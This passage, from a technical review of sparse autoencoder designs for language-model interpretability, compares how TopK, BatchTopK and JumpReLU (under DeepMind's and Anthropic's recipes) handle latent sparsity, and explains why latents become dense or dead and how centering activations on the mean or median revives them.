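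Several other measurements changed at about the same point. As k increased, removing a latent affected fewer of the language model's output predictions, but this trend reversed at k = 512. Single latents also became worse at identifying known concepts in 61 classification tasks. The researchers found the latents noticeably less interpretable, though they describe this as an anecdotal impression.

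One automated measure, which uses short token patterns to explain latents, moved in the opposite direction. The patterns easily explained the latents of the dictionary with 2,048 latents and k = 512, because a latent that fires almost everywhere is trivial to predict. The measure depends only on whether a latent fires, not how strongly, so latents can score well on it because they are dense.

They report these density measurements only for GPT-2 small. For GPT-4 there is indirect evidence from a formula that they fitted to the reconstruction error of autoencoders with k from 32 to 512. The part of the error that depends on the width M falls in proportion to

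$$M^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)}$$

Doubling the width removes about 11% of this part at k = 32 and 18% at k = 512, so extra latents help more when k is larger. But on GPT-2 small, the error at k = 512 became much less sensitive to width. The difference makes sense if the dense regime depends on k relative to the dimension of the activations, which is 768 in GPT-2 small and presumably far larger in GPT-4. The formula doesn't include firing frequencies, though, so it can't show that the GPT-4 dictionaries had no dense latents.

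### Changing k after training

A researcher may want a different number of active latents from the one used in training, since nobody knows in advance which k gives the most interpretable result. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with one k and then tested them with another, k′. Ideally, the strongest latents would give a rough reconstruction of x and each weaker one would refine it, so one autoencoder would work for any k′. Gao and colleagues call this a progressive code.

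TopK training produced such a code only up to the original k. Keeping slightly more than k latents still reduced the error, but keeping more than that made it substantially worse, with a milder effect on the language model's predictions. The researchers describe this as a kind of overfitting to k. It probably happens because a latent outside the top k on a given token gets no gradient from that token. The latent's pre-activation may well be positive, but training has never adjusted it to fit with the other latents active on that token.

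They also replaced TopK with JumpReLU at test time, using one fixed threshold θ for all latents, so the number of active latents varies by token. With θ = 1 in the example above, three latents fire on token A and none on token B. When average L0 was below the training k, the fixed threshold and TopK reconstructed activations equally well, but above k the fixed threshold did worse.

Multi-TopK changes the training loss to repair this:

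$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

For k = 32, each training step computes the error with the 32 largest latents and again with the 128 largest, then adds an eighth of the second error to the first. Latents ranked 33rd to 128th on a token now get some gradient from the second error. This was enough to produce a progressive code at every k′, and the fixed threshold then performed almost exactly as well as TopK, even above the original k. The error at k itself was slightly higher, so the researchers still recommend training a separate autoencoder for each k.

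Multi-TopK makes the number of active latents more flexible, but both terms in its loss are reconstruction errors, so, like plain TopK, it has no term that depends on how often a latent fires. Gao and colleagues evaluated its reconstructions and did not report its effect on firing frequencies.

### One budget for the whole batch

Gao and colleagues list the fixed count as a weakness of TopK. They would have preferred to constrain the average number of latents, since some tokens probably need more than others. BatchTopK does this during training. For a batch of B tokens, it keeps the Bk largest of all B × M pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The average is still exactly k per token, but an individual token may get many more or far fewer.

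In the two-token example, TopK keeps two latents on each token. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the whole table, which are 3.1, 2.2, 1.9 and 0.9. Token A now has three active latents and token B has one:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Latents 1 and 3 | Latents 1 and 4 |
| BatchTopK | Latents 1, 3 and 4 | Latent 1 |

Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, BatchTopK gives up an error reduction of 0.49 on token B to gain one of 3.61 on token A. *Priors in Time* (2025), a paper on the assumptions built into autoencoder designs, describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK using Lagrange multipliers. A Lagrange multiplier measures how much the result of an optimization problem would improve if a limit were relaxed slightly. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch and so assigns active latents to the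 tokens where they reduce the error most.

In this example, each latent fires equally often under both rules. Latent 1 fires on both tokens, latents 3 and 4 each fire on one, and the other two never fire. Under BatchTopK, latent 4 fires on token A instead of token B. Under either rule, a latent that fires on every token uses one of every k places in the batch.

Tokens compete for active latents under BatchTopK, so the scale of their activations matters. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation at the first position of a text has more than ten times the norm of those at other positions. Such a token could take active latents from other tokens in the batch simply because its activation is larger. *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*, the forum post that introduced the method in July 2024, avoids much of this problem by normalizing the activations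 first.

Bussmann and colleagues confirmed that the counts vary, with their autoencoder using one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. A peak at the low end of the distribution came from the beginning-of-sequence token, where the language model has almost no information to represent. They cite this token as an example of why a fixed count is wasteful.

This marker alone frees very few latents per token. The sequences were up to 128 tokens long, so if k is 32 and the marker uses one latent, the other 127 tokens in a full-length sequence share 31 extra active latents, or about a quarter of a latent each. Any large gain must come mainly from differences among ordinary tokens.

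### One threshold for every latent

Selecting across a batch causes a problem once training is over. Whether a latent fires on a token depends on which other tokens happen to be in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold for inference. They record the smallest positive activation that survives in each of several batches and take the average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\min\{\,f_i(x) : x \in X,\ f_i(x) > 0\,\}\right]$$

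Here X is a batch. In the example, the smallest value kept is 0.9. If the average of this minimum over many batches were 1.0, token A would keep its three latents and token B would have none. L0 is then no longer exactly k, and it could differ more from k on text unlike the training data.

In the original experiments, the threshold slightly improved reconstruction. The forum post suggests that batch selection is a noisier version of the same threshold, since the cut-off varies slightly between batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still trains with exact batch selection and then uses a threshold estimated from training statistics, and Barez and colleagues describe the switch as part of the method.

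With the threshold in place, a BatchTopK autoencoder computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU autoencoder whose latents all share one threshold, θ. A latent whose pre-activation exceeds θ on every token is always on. Training can still make a latent activate less often by lowering its encoder bias, but apart from AuxK, only the reconstruction error affects that bias.

Switching between TopK and BatchTopK after training works poorly in both directions, so the benefit does not come only from choosing larger activations. The dictionary has to be trained with the selection rule it will use. This fits the OpenAI results on thresholds. Selecting an average of k latents per token across a batch gives some tokens more than k, and an autoencoder trained with TopK reconstructs badly when more than k latents are active.

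### What the BatchTopK experiments measured

Bussmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 3,072 to 24,576, and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents. They set k to 16, 32 or 64 and trained each autoencoder on a billion tokens. BatchTopK generally had a lower reconstruction error than TopK at the same k, and it damaged the language model's predictions less.

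These experiments provide very little evidence about dense or dead latents. The paper contains no histogram of firing frequencies and no counts of dead latents or latents above 10%. Its only distribution shows how many latents fire on each token. In a table of activations with a row for each token and a column for each latent, that distribution describes the row totals, while firing frequencies come from the column totals. As the two-token example shows, the row totals can change while the column totals stay the same. The largest k is also only a twelfth of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, well below the range where Gao and colleagues began to find dense solutions.

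The forum post does give AuxK's rule for choosing which latents to revive during training, which is five batches without firing. At 4,096 tokens per batch, that is 20,480 tokens, about 1/500 of the usual 10 million, so a dead count based on this rule would not be comparable with OpenAI's.

Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues later measured the share of dense latents, those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, in BatchTopK autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia 160M (*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, 2025). They argue that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which rare but very strong activations displace latents that fire steadily at moderate strength. Their alternative scores every latent over the batch, keeps only the ℓk highest-scoring ones and then applies BatchTopK to those. In two versions of this method, the share of dense latents was two to three times that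 of ordinary BatchTopK. They conclude that BatchTopK underuses dense latents.

The method's arithmetic may explain much of that increase. If only ℓk latents can fill the Bk places in a batch, each fires on 1/ℓ of the batch's tokens on average. At ℓ = 5, that is 20%, twice the cut-off. The admitted latents can change from batch to batch, which lowers their frequency over the whole dataset, but a smaller pool still raises firing frequencies.

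The scoring rule doesn't clearly favour steady latents either. Oozeer and colleagues say that a latent with strength 10 on half the tokens should outrank one with strength 100 on 5% of them. Their formula, the square root of the summed squares, gives the opposite order, since the root-mean-square strengths are 7.1 and 22.4. The other successful version uses the sum of squares, which ranks latents in the same order as the square root does.

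The change also worsened reconstruction. At ℓ = 5, the square-root version left 4.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.5% for BatchTopK. The researchers found no evidence that the additional dense latents made the dictionary more interpretable.

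## JumpReLU: a learned threshold for each latent

Researchers estimate a single threshold from past batches for all the latents in a BatchTopK autoencoder. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and learns it during training. A threshold has no ordinary gradient, so training needs a substitute gradient. Google DeepMind published one training method in 2024 and Anthropic published another in 2025. The two methods differ in which weights the sparsity penalty can change.

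A JumpReLU autoencoder learns its thresholds during training, so it trains with the same rule it will use afterwards. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures how much switching rules after training can worsen reconstruction in cross-layer transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that read one layer's activation and reconstruct feed-forward outputs at that layer and later ones. The unexplained variance was 26.98% with BatchTopK selection during training and 29.04% after fixed thresholds replaced the selection.

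### The function and its penalty

With H for the step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, a JumpReLU latent with threshold θ_i outputs

$$f_i(x) = \pi_i(x)\,H(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i)$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it with an L0 penalty, which is a sum of the same steps:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} H(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i)$$

The sum counts the latents that fire. Each one adds λ to the loss whether its activation is 1 or 100, so shrinking an activation doesn't lower the penalty unless the latent stops firing.

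In the one-dimensional case used earlier for L1, a signal has size m along a latent's direction. Firing at full strength lowers the squared error by m² and adds a penalty of λ, so the best rule is to output m when m is above √λ and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.5, the cut-off is about 0.71, and a signal of 1 comes out as 1. An L1 penalty with the same λ would reduce it to 0.75.

### A gradient for a step

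If a latent has a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 3 on some token, raising the threshold to 1.01 changes neither the latent's output nor the number of active latents. The slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is therefore zero on that token. The only exception is a pre-activation exactly at the threshold, where the output jumps from 1 to 0. Ordinary gradient descent would therefore never move the threshold.

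The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because raising a threshold slightly switches off a small share of firings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its slope, which can be written as

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[V_i(x) \mid \pi_i(x) = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\,\rho_i(\theta_i)$$

Here ρ_i(θ_i) is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation at the threshold, which measures how common borderline tokens are. V_i is the amount by which a borderline firing lowers the squared error. If r_i is the error left when the latent is off, and d_i has length 1, then

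$$V_i = \|r_i\|^2 - \|r_i - \theta_i d_i\|^2 = 2\theta_i\,d_i \cdot r_i - \theta_i^2$$

Gradient descent raises a latent's threshold when activations just above the threshold reduce reconstruction error by less than the sparsity penalty λ on average, and lowers it when they reduce the error by more.

Suppose the threshold is 1, λ is 0.5, and on borderline tokens the error without the latent has a component of 0.7 along d_i. Firing on one of these tokens reduces the squared error by 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, which is less than the penalty of λ. If the density of pre-activations at the threshold is 0.02, raising the threshold by 0.01 switches the latent off on 0.02% of tokens. The average squared error rises by 0.00008 and the average penalty falls by 0.0001. The slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is therefore −0.002, so training raises the threshold.

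A batch rarely contains a token exactly at the threshold, so training has to estimate this slope from tokens nearby. The straight-through estimator treats each jump as a ramp of width ε when it computes gradients, while the actual output still jumps. For pre-activations within ε/2 of the threshold, it uses

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \theta_i} \approx -\frac{\theta_i}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta_i} \approx -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

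and outside that window it uses zero. At the jump the output falls by θ_i and the count falls by 1, so these slopes spread each drop evenly over the window.

With ε = 0.2, the window in the example runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and contains about four of every 1,000 tokens. Suppose two are just below the threshold and two just above. Each token contributes 2θ_i times the current error along d_i, minus λ. Below the threshold, the latent is off and the error is 0.7, so each token contributes 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. Above it, the latent is on and the error is −0.3, so each token contributes −0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1. The four contributions add up to −0.4, and dividing by 1,000 tokens and by ε gives −0.002, the same slope as before.

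This is a form of kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a density from a sample. A narrow window includes few tokens, which makes the estimate noisy, while a wide one biases the estimate by including tokens that aren't near the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several widths and chose 0.001, for activations rescaled to a mean squared length of 1, and found that the shape of the ramp made little difference.

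### The penalty trains only the thresholds

The step function is also flat with respect to the pre-activation, and DeepMind's recipe supplies a substitute gradient only for the threshold. The penalty therefore trains only the threshold, while the encoder weights, decoder weights and biases learn from reconstruction error alone. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compare this to TopK, whose weights are also trained only to reconstruct.

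This matters most for a latent far above its threshold. Another latent in the same dictionary might also have a threshold of 1, but a pre-activation close to 10 on nearly every token. It adds about 0.5 per token to the loss. But none of its pre-activations fall inside the window, so its threshold gets no gradient, and the penalty never gives its other weights a gradient. Only the reconstruction error can make it fire less often. An L1 penalty with the same λ would push its activation down on every token.

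In an extreme case, the latent outputs exactly 10 on every token. The decoder bias could supply the same constant vector, which would remove the penalty of 0.5 without changing the reconstruction. With an L1 penalty, training would gradually shrink the latent while the bias changed to replace its contribution. With DeepMind's recipe, if the reconstruction is already perfect, every gradient is zero and the latent stays on.

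A real dense latent usually varies in strength, and the bias can't reproduce that variation. If nothing else in the dictionary covers the same direction, a firing at strength 10 lowers the squared error by up to 100 for a penalty of 0.5, so keeping the latent on is the right choice under this loss. The recipe does not distinguish such a latent from a replaceable one, because it tests only borderline firings.

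Unlike TopK, JumpReLU doesn't fix the number of latents that fire, so an always-on latent raises L0 by 1 instead of taking another latent's place. A researcher who wants the old L0 back will raise λ, which raises the thresholds of latents that do have borderline firings. Most of the reduction in L0 therefore comes from the sparser latents firing less often.

The same estimator can also aim for a chosen L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the penalty with

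$$\lambda \left(\frac{\|f(x)\|_0}{L0_{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the trained dictionaries came close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as those trained with the ordinary penalty. This version of the penalty still depends only on the total number of active latents, so it does not specifically penalize latents that fire often.

JumpReLU dictionaries have more latents with firing frequencies above 10% than gated ones do. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a change to the loss could address this problem directly, but warned that JumpReLU might lose its reconstruction advantage over gated autoencoders if these dense latents were removed. Smith and colleagues later tried such a change, using a penalty that includes the square of each latent's firing frequency.

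### How far a threshold has to travel

DeepMind's recipe starts every threshold at 0.001. In Gemma 2 9B, where activations have 3,584 dimensions, an activation of length 1 has a typical component of about 1/√3,584, or 0.017, along a random direction. This is far above the starting threshold, so nearly half of all latents fire on a given token at first, and the thresholds must rise a long way before the code is sparse.

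The thresholds can't rise quickly. The recipe trains the logarithm of each threshold, which keeps the threshold positive, with a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵. Adam, the optimizer, moves a parameter by at most about one learning rate per step on average. A tenfold rise would therefore take about 33,000 steps, or 135 million tokens at a batch size of 4,096, even if every step went in the same direction. Noise in the estimated gradient makes it slower. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained for 8 billion tokens, which was long enough, but a short run might not be.

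Some independent evidence suggests that thresholds learn slowly. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) used JumpReLU in an adapter, a small add-on network that steers a language model by adjusting its latents. The thresholds began to train effectively only at learning rates about 1,000 times higher than the adapter's other weights could tolerate. Even then, the adapter did no better than a version with an L1 penalty, although tuning time was limited. The factor may not apply to autoencoders, which have a different task.

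### Anthropic's recipe

In January 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published its own way of training JumpReLU autoencoders. It keeps the activation function and the straight-through estimator but changes most of what surrounds them:

| | Rajamanoharan and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on an active latent | λ | λ tanh(4 f_i‖d_i‖) |
| What the penalty trains | Thresholds | Thresholds, encoder and decoder directions |
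| Window width ε | 0.001, for activations of length about 1 | 2, for activations of length about √n |
| Increase in λ | Over the first 40 million tokens | Over the whole of training |
| Starting point | All thresholds at 0.001 | Each latent fires on a share 10,000/M of inputs |

The tanh penalty approximates a count of active latents. It measures a latent's contribution as f_i‖d_i‖, like the weighted L1 penalty. A contribution of 0.25 adds 0.76λ to the loss and a contribution of 1 adds 0.999λ, beyond which the penalty barely grows. Because tanh has a nonzero gradient, unlike a step function, the penalty can lower a weak latent's pre-activation through its encoder weights and bias until the latent drops below its threshold, even if the threshold doesn't rise.

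This slope shrinks to almost nothing for strong latents. The slope with respect to the size of the contribution is 1.7λ at 0.25, 0.005λ at 1, and practically zero at 10. The penalty now reaches all the weights involved, but it barely pushes down a latent that contributes strongly on every token. This recipe would also leave the latent on in the constant example above.

When Anthropic combined a tanh penalty with ReLU in February 2024, it got the large group of dense latents described earlier, which the team could not remove. The 2025 version adds learned thresholds and a different schedule. The team says it did not extensively test the individual choices, and it published no firing frequencies for this version, so it is unknown whether the additions fix the earlier problem.

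Anthropic's window is far wider than DeepMind's, even after adjusting for scale. In Gemma 2 2B, where n is 2,304, activations have a length of about 48 under Anthropic's scaling. A window of 2 is then about 0.042 in DeepMind's units, roughly 40 times the width DeepMind used. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic also lets the decoder directions change length.

The starting weights make the window effectively even wider. Encoder directions start as the decoder directions multiplied by n/M, so the initial pre-activations vary little, typically by about 0.04 with 2,304 dimensions and 32,768 latents. The window extends 1 to either side of the threshold. The team then sets each encoder bias so that the latent fires at the chosen rate, which places its pre-activations near the threshold. As a result, nearly every token initially gives nearly every threshold a gradient. By a similar estimate,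 only about 2% of initial pre-activations fall inside the window in DeepMind's setup.

Starting each latent at a frequency of 10,000/M means about 10,000 latents fire on each input, whatever the dictionary's width. Each latent starts at 31% in a dictionary of 32,768, well above the 10% cut-off for dense latents, and at 1% in a dictionary of a million. The penalty coefficient then rises from zero, so L0 can fall gradually as latents find useful directions. The team believes this initialization is important for avoiding dead latents, and adds a small term called the pre-act loss for the same purpose.

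The slow increase in λ could also have the drawback of favoring latents that are both strong and frequent. A latent that grows strong early, while λ is still small, may already be where tanh is nearly flat by the time the penalty reaches full size. This possibility is inferred from the formula, not from a direct test.

### Testing the recipe against BatchTopK

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compared JumpReLU autoencoders trained with Anthropic's method to BatchTopK ones. It changed Anthropic's schedule by raising λ over only the first 100 million tokens and keeping the learning rate constant, so its results don't test the slow increase in λ.

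The first experiment used artificial data in which 50 known concepts occupy 100 dimensions and 11 concepts are present on average. The trained autoencoder's L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ. BatchTopK's L0 can't adjust to the right number in this way because k is fixed.

Both designs were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at many levels of sparsity, using a billion tokens. A benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks then measured how well 16 latents could identify known concepts. The designs performed similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0.

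Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that separate thresholds explain the gap. In a BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 750, they found signs that some latents were firing too often and others too rarely, which a single shared threshold can't correct. The learned JumpReLU thresholds also varied more as L0 rose.

BatchTopK can still adjust individual latents through their encoder biases, which varied much more than JumpReLU's. But the bias's two roles then conflict again, and JumpReLU avoids this conflict by using separate thresholds.

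Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report neither dead-latent counts nor firing frequencies, and they did not train autoencoders with DeepMind's original recipe, so the comparison provides little evidence about always-on latents. Some of the dictionaries must have been fairly dense, however. If they had 32,768 latents, like others in the paper, an L0 of 2,000 implies a mean firing frequency of 6%. JumpReLU's advantage at high L0 is therefore not evidence that it keeps individual latents from firing often.

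*SynthSAEBench* found that DeepMind's penalty trained well on artificial data and left few dead latents once the window width and starting threshold were both set to 1.0. Relative to the length of the activations, which is about 28 in this data, that window is roughly 36 times as wide as the original and close to Anthropic's. Of Anthropic's changes, the wide window may therefore matter more than the tanh penalty, at least for training the thresholds. At L0 values of 20 and 25, JumpReLU and BatchTopK identified the known concepts almost equally well.

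Results on dead latents conflict. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of artificial data and found zero to three dead latents in JumpReLU dictionaries of 4,096, compared with roughly 37 to 217 in BatchTopK dictionaries. But in *Cross-Layer TopK*, JumpReLU left 41.2% of 32,768 latents dead, while three TopK designs left 3.0% to 3.2% dead.

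The cross-layer researchers attribute the problem to the λ schedule. They found that a large fraction of latents died when L0 fell too fast, so they had to tune λ over repeated runs to make L0 fall gradually. Their JumpReLU transcoder never reached the target sparsity. Raising λ slowly makes sense because a latent that falls too far below its threshold stops receiving any gradient from the reconstruction error or the L0 penalty.

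Both recipes are still used. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies DeepMind's L0 penalty to Qwen3, a family of open language models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trains its transcoders with Anthropic's recipe, raising λ to 10 over all of training and using a pre-act loss ten times as strong as Anthropic's.

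## Why latents die and what revives them

A JumpReLU latent that falls too far below its threshold stops learning, and latents in the other four designs can stop learning in much the same way. The share that ends up dead varies widely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three ReLU dictionaries on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% of latents were dead in the dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the dictionary of 4 million and 65% in the dictionary of 34 million, leaving only 12 million live in the largest. Gao and colleagues lost up to 90% of latents in a TopK dictionary of 2 million for GPT-2 small when they used no countermeasures. With countermeasures, only 7% were dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents and reconstructed GPT-4's activations.

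Some of these latents may be rare rather than dead. Suppose L0 is 300, the upper limit that Templeton and colleagues give, and firing frequencies form a bell curve on a logarithmic axis with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Then about 1%, 4% and 21% of latents in the three Anthropic dictionaries would fire less than once per 10 million tokens, the number used to test for dead latents. Rarity could explain much of the 2%, but not the 35% or the 65%. The same recipe, with the weighted L1 penalty, had left under 1% of latents dead in Anthropic's earlier experiments, so success on one model or at one width doesn't guarantee success on another.

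### Why a silent latent cannot recover on its own

Training adjusts a latent's encoder weights w_i and decoder direction d_i according to the slope of the loss. For the reconstruction error on one token, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\partial w_i} = -2\,\big(d_i \cdot (x-\hat{x})\big)\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \pi_i}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\partial d_i} = -2\,f_i\,(x-\hat{x})$$

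When the latent is off, f_i and ∂f_i/∂π_i are both zero, so both slopes are zero too, even if the latent's direction could remove most of the remaining error. A live latent can still learn from the tokens on which it fires, but a dead latent has no such tokens to learn from.

A dead latent can therefore become active again only if other parts of the autoencoder change, or if researchers give it new weights or an artificial gradient.

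### A large mean makes some latents dead and others always on

Simon, Adams and Zou explain why many latents are dead before training starts in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. In some networks, a few dimensions of the activation have a large, nearly constant value on every input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent has an encoder weight of 0.01 on that dimension, the dimension adds about 10 to its pre-activation on every input. The other dimensions typically change the pre-activation by only about 1, so the latent always fires. If the weight is −0.01 instead, the dimension subtracts about 10 and the latent never fires.

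More generally, the pre-activation splits into a fixed part and a part that varies with the input. If μ is the mean activation and all biases start at zero,

$$\pi_i(x) = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The fixed part of a latent's pre-activation, or shift, can kill the latent in two ways. If the shift is strongly negative, no input can raise the pre-activation above zero. If it is positive but smaller than the shifts of many other latents, the pre-activation may be above zero on every token but never rank among the k largest. The second way occurs only in designs that select latents by rank.

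Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem as

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

Here σ is the vector of standard deviations, one for each dimension. (This γ has nothing to do with the one that measures shrinkage.) For a random encoder direction of length 1 in n dimensions, the shift is roughly normal with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√n, and the varying part is roughly normal with standard deviation ‖σ‖/√n. Over 100,000 tokens, the largest value of the varying part is about C = 4.26 of its standard deviations. A shift more negative than that leaves the latent dead, which happens with probability

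$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The number of dimensions cancels out.

For TopK, the pre-activation also has to exceed those of all but k latents. When γ is large, nearly the same latents have the largest pre-activations on every token, so the level to beat is almost fixed. It lies t_k standard deviations above the average shift, and the probability of death becomes

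$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{M}\right)$$

With k = 64 and a width M of 8,192, t_k is 2.42. The two formulas then give:

| | γ = 3 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Never above zero | Φ(−1.42) = 8% | Φ(−0.28) = 39% |
| Never in the top 64 | Φ(1.00) = 84% | Φ(2.14) = 98% |

The lower row also counts the latents in the upper row. About 76% of latents at γ = 3, and about 60% at γ = 15, are above zero on some token but never rank in the top k. As γ grows further, the ReLU figure approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. The TopK figure approaches 1 − k/M, or 99.2%.

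The same shift creates always-on latents. Positive and negative shifts are equally likely, so an untrained ReLU autoencoder has equal numbers of latents that fire on every token and latents that never fire. Each group makes up 8% of all latents at γ = 3 and 39% at γ = 15.

TopK has fewer always-on latents, but they fill many of the k places on each token. By the same reasoning, the share of latents that never drop out of the top k is 1 − Φ(t_k + C/γ). At γ = 15 that is about 28 of the 8,192 latents, which fill 28 of the 64 places on every token. Only about 134 latents ever fire, so their mean frequency is 64/134, or 48%. At γ = 3, about 1,300 latents fire at least once, with a mean frequency of 5%, and probably none is always on. A large mean can therefore produce both dead and dense latents, at least before training.

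### How well the formula predicts death

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial data, where they could set γ directly. The share of dead latents rose steadily with γ, and the ReLU formula matched it closely. The TopK formula became accurate above γ = 3, so the 84% in the table is less certain than the 98%.

They then measured untrained autoencoders on 454 model-layer combinations from language, image, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 when "dead" meant never rising above zero and 0.89 when it meant never reaching the top k. These correlations show only that layers with a higher γ tend to have more dead latents, but the formulas also came close to the actual rates on many layers without any fitting.

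The agreement depends on how researchers measure γ. Multiplying a token's activation by ten multiplies every initial pre-activation by ten and leaves their order unchanged, but such differences in scale between tokens inflate ‖σ‖. The researchers therefore normalized each token's activation before computing γ. Without this step, the correlation within one image model, DINOv3-7B, was −0.61, the opposite of the expected sign.

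The ReLU formula also overestimates death when activations have heavy tails. On layer 29 of ESM3, a protein model, the largest value of the varying part was typically 8 standard deviations, not 4.3. These rare extremes activate latents that the formula counts as dead. On some layers of ESM3 and another protein model, the number of latents that never rose above zero was 5% to 15% lower than predicted.

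### Recovery during training

Training revives many of these latents, but how quickly depends heavily on how they died. Simon and colleagues tracked both kinds on artificial data with γ = 20. Latents that had been above zero but never in the top k returned within about 200,000 steps. The live latents first learned to reproduce the mean. Their activations then shrank, which lowered the level other latents had to reach to enter the top k.

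Latents whose pre-activations never rise above zero can recover only if the decoder bias, b_dec, changes. The encoder in these experiments subtracts b_dec from x, so the negative shift in a latent's pre-activation disappears as b_dec approaches μ. With b_dec frozen, none of these latents recovered. In an encoder that doesn't subtract b_dec, changing it can't revive them, because the pre-activation depends only on x and the latent's own weights and bias.

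The bias approaches μ slowly when the mean is large. At γ = 5 or below, it reached about 99% of μ within 200,000 steps. At γ = 20, it reached only about 90% after 2 million steps, or roughly 8 billion tokens. At γ = 30 and above, it reached 50% to 70% of μ, and 75% to 90% of all latents were still dead.

One reason is that an encoder weight multiplies the input, so a small change in the weight has a large effect when the input is large, while a change in the bias has the same effect whatever the input. The other reason is that live latents learn the mean first, which leaves little error to train the bias. When the researchers froze all the latents at γ = 20, the bias alone reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps.

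The absolute size of the mean therefore matters as well as γ. AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and both start with about 98% of latents dead, as the formula predicts. But ‖μ‖ is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3 and 83% in ESM3. AlphaFold3's activation has 384 dimensions, so even if its mean were spread evenly over all of them, each entry of the bias would have to move by about 4,100. Adam would need around four million steps to do this at a learning rate of 0.001, the highest in the experiments on real models.

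Recovery can also kill live latents. As the strongest latents shrink and the level needed to reach the top k falls, some latents drop below zero and get stuck there. At γ = 20, one latent died this way for every two that returned to the top k. At γ = 30, deaths and returns were about equal, so the number of dead latents hardly changed even though many individual latents had died or recovered.

### Subtracting the mean

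A simple remedy is to start b_dec at the mean instead of learning it during training, which removes the shift from every pre-activation at once. On untrained autoencoders, this reduced the share of dead latents from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, without any other countermeasure. On layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without this change, and almost none were with it.

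The additional live latents were useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that identified them well. A centered dictionary of 2,048 latents covered 100, while an uncentered one four times as large covered 73.

The average can be a poor choice of center. In ModernBERT-Large, a language model, a few tokens have extremely large activations, which pull the average away from typical activations. Centering on the average raised the share of latents dead at the start in one layer from 34.5% to 88.3%. Centering on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced the share to zero. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median by default, as did Gao and colleagues.

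Centering doesn't help enough when activations vary in very few directions. In Evo1, a genomic model, four of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. Latents aligned with those directions have the largest pre-activations on almost every input. Even after centering, 73% of latents were dead before training and about 58% were dead afterwards. Whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, removed the initial deaths, but it also makes reconstructing minor directions count as much as reconstructing major ones.

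In the language models that Simon and colleagues tested, centering makes little difference by the end of training. In GPT-2's worst layer, up to a third of latents were dead at the start, but γ is low enough there for training to revive them.

### What depends on the activation function

The data's mean and directions of variance cause problems in several autoencoder designs. Simon and colleagues also trained JumpReLU autoencoders with a target L0 of 64. Centering reduced the share of dead latents from 62.8% to zero on the image model DINOv2-L, and from 67.7% to zero on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. It also left no dead latents on AlphaFold3 and Evo1, but L0 rose above 640, ten times the target, so these autoencoders avoided dead latents by giving up sparsity. Centering helped ReLU autoencoders too, although L0 varied between runs, which makes exact comparisons difficult.

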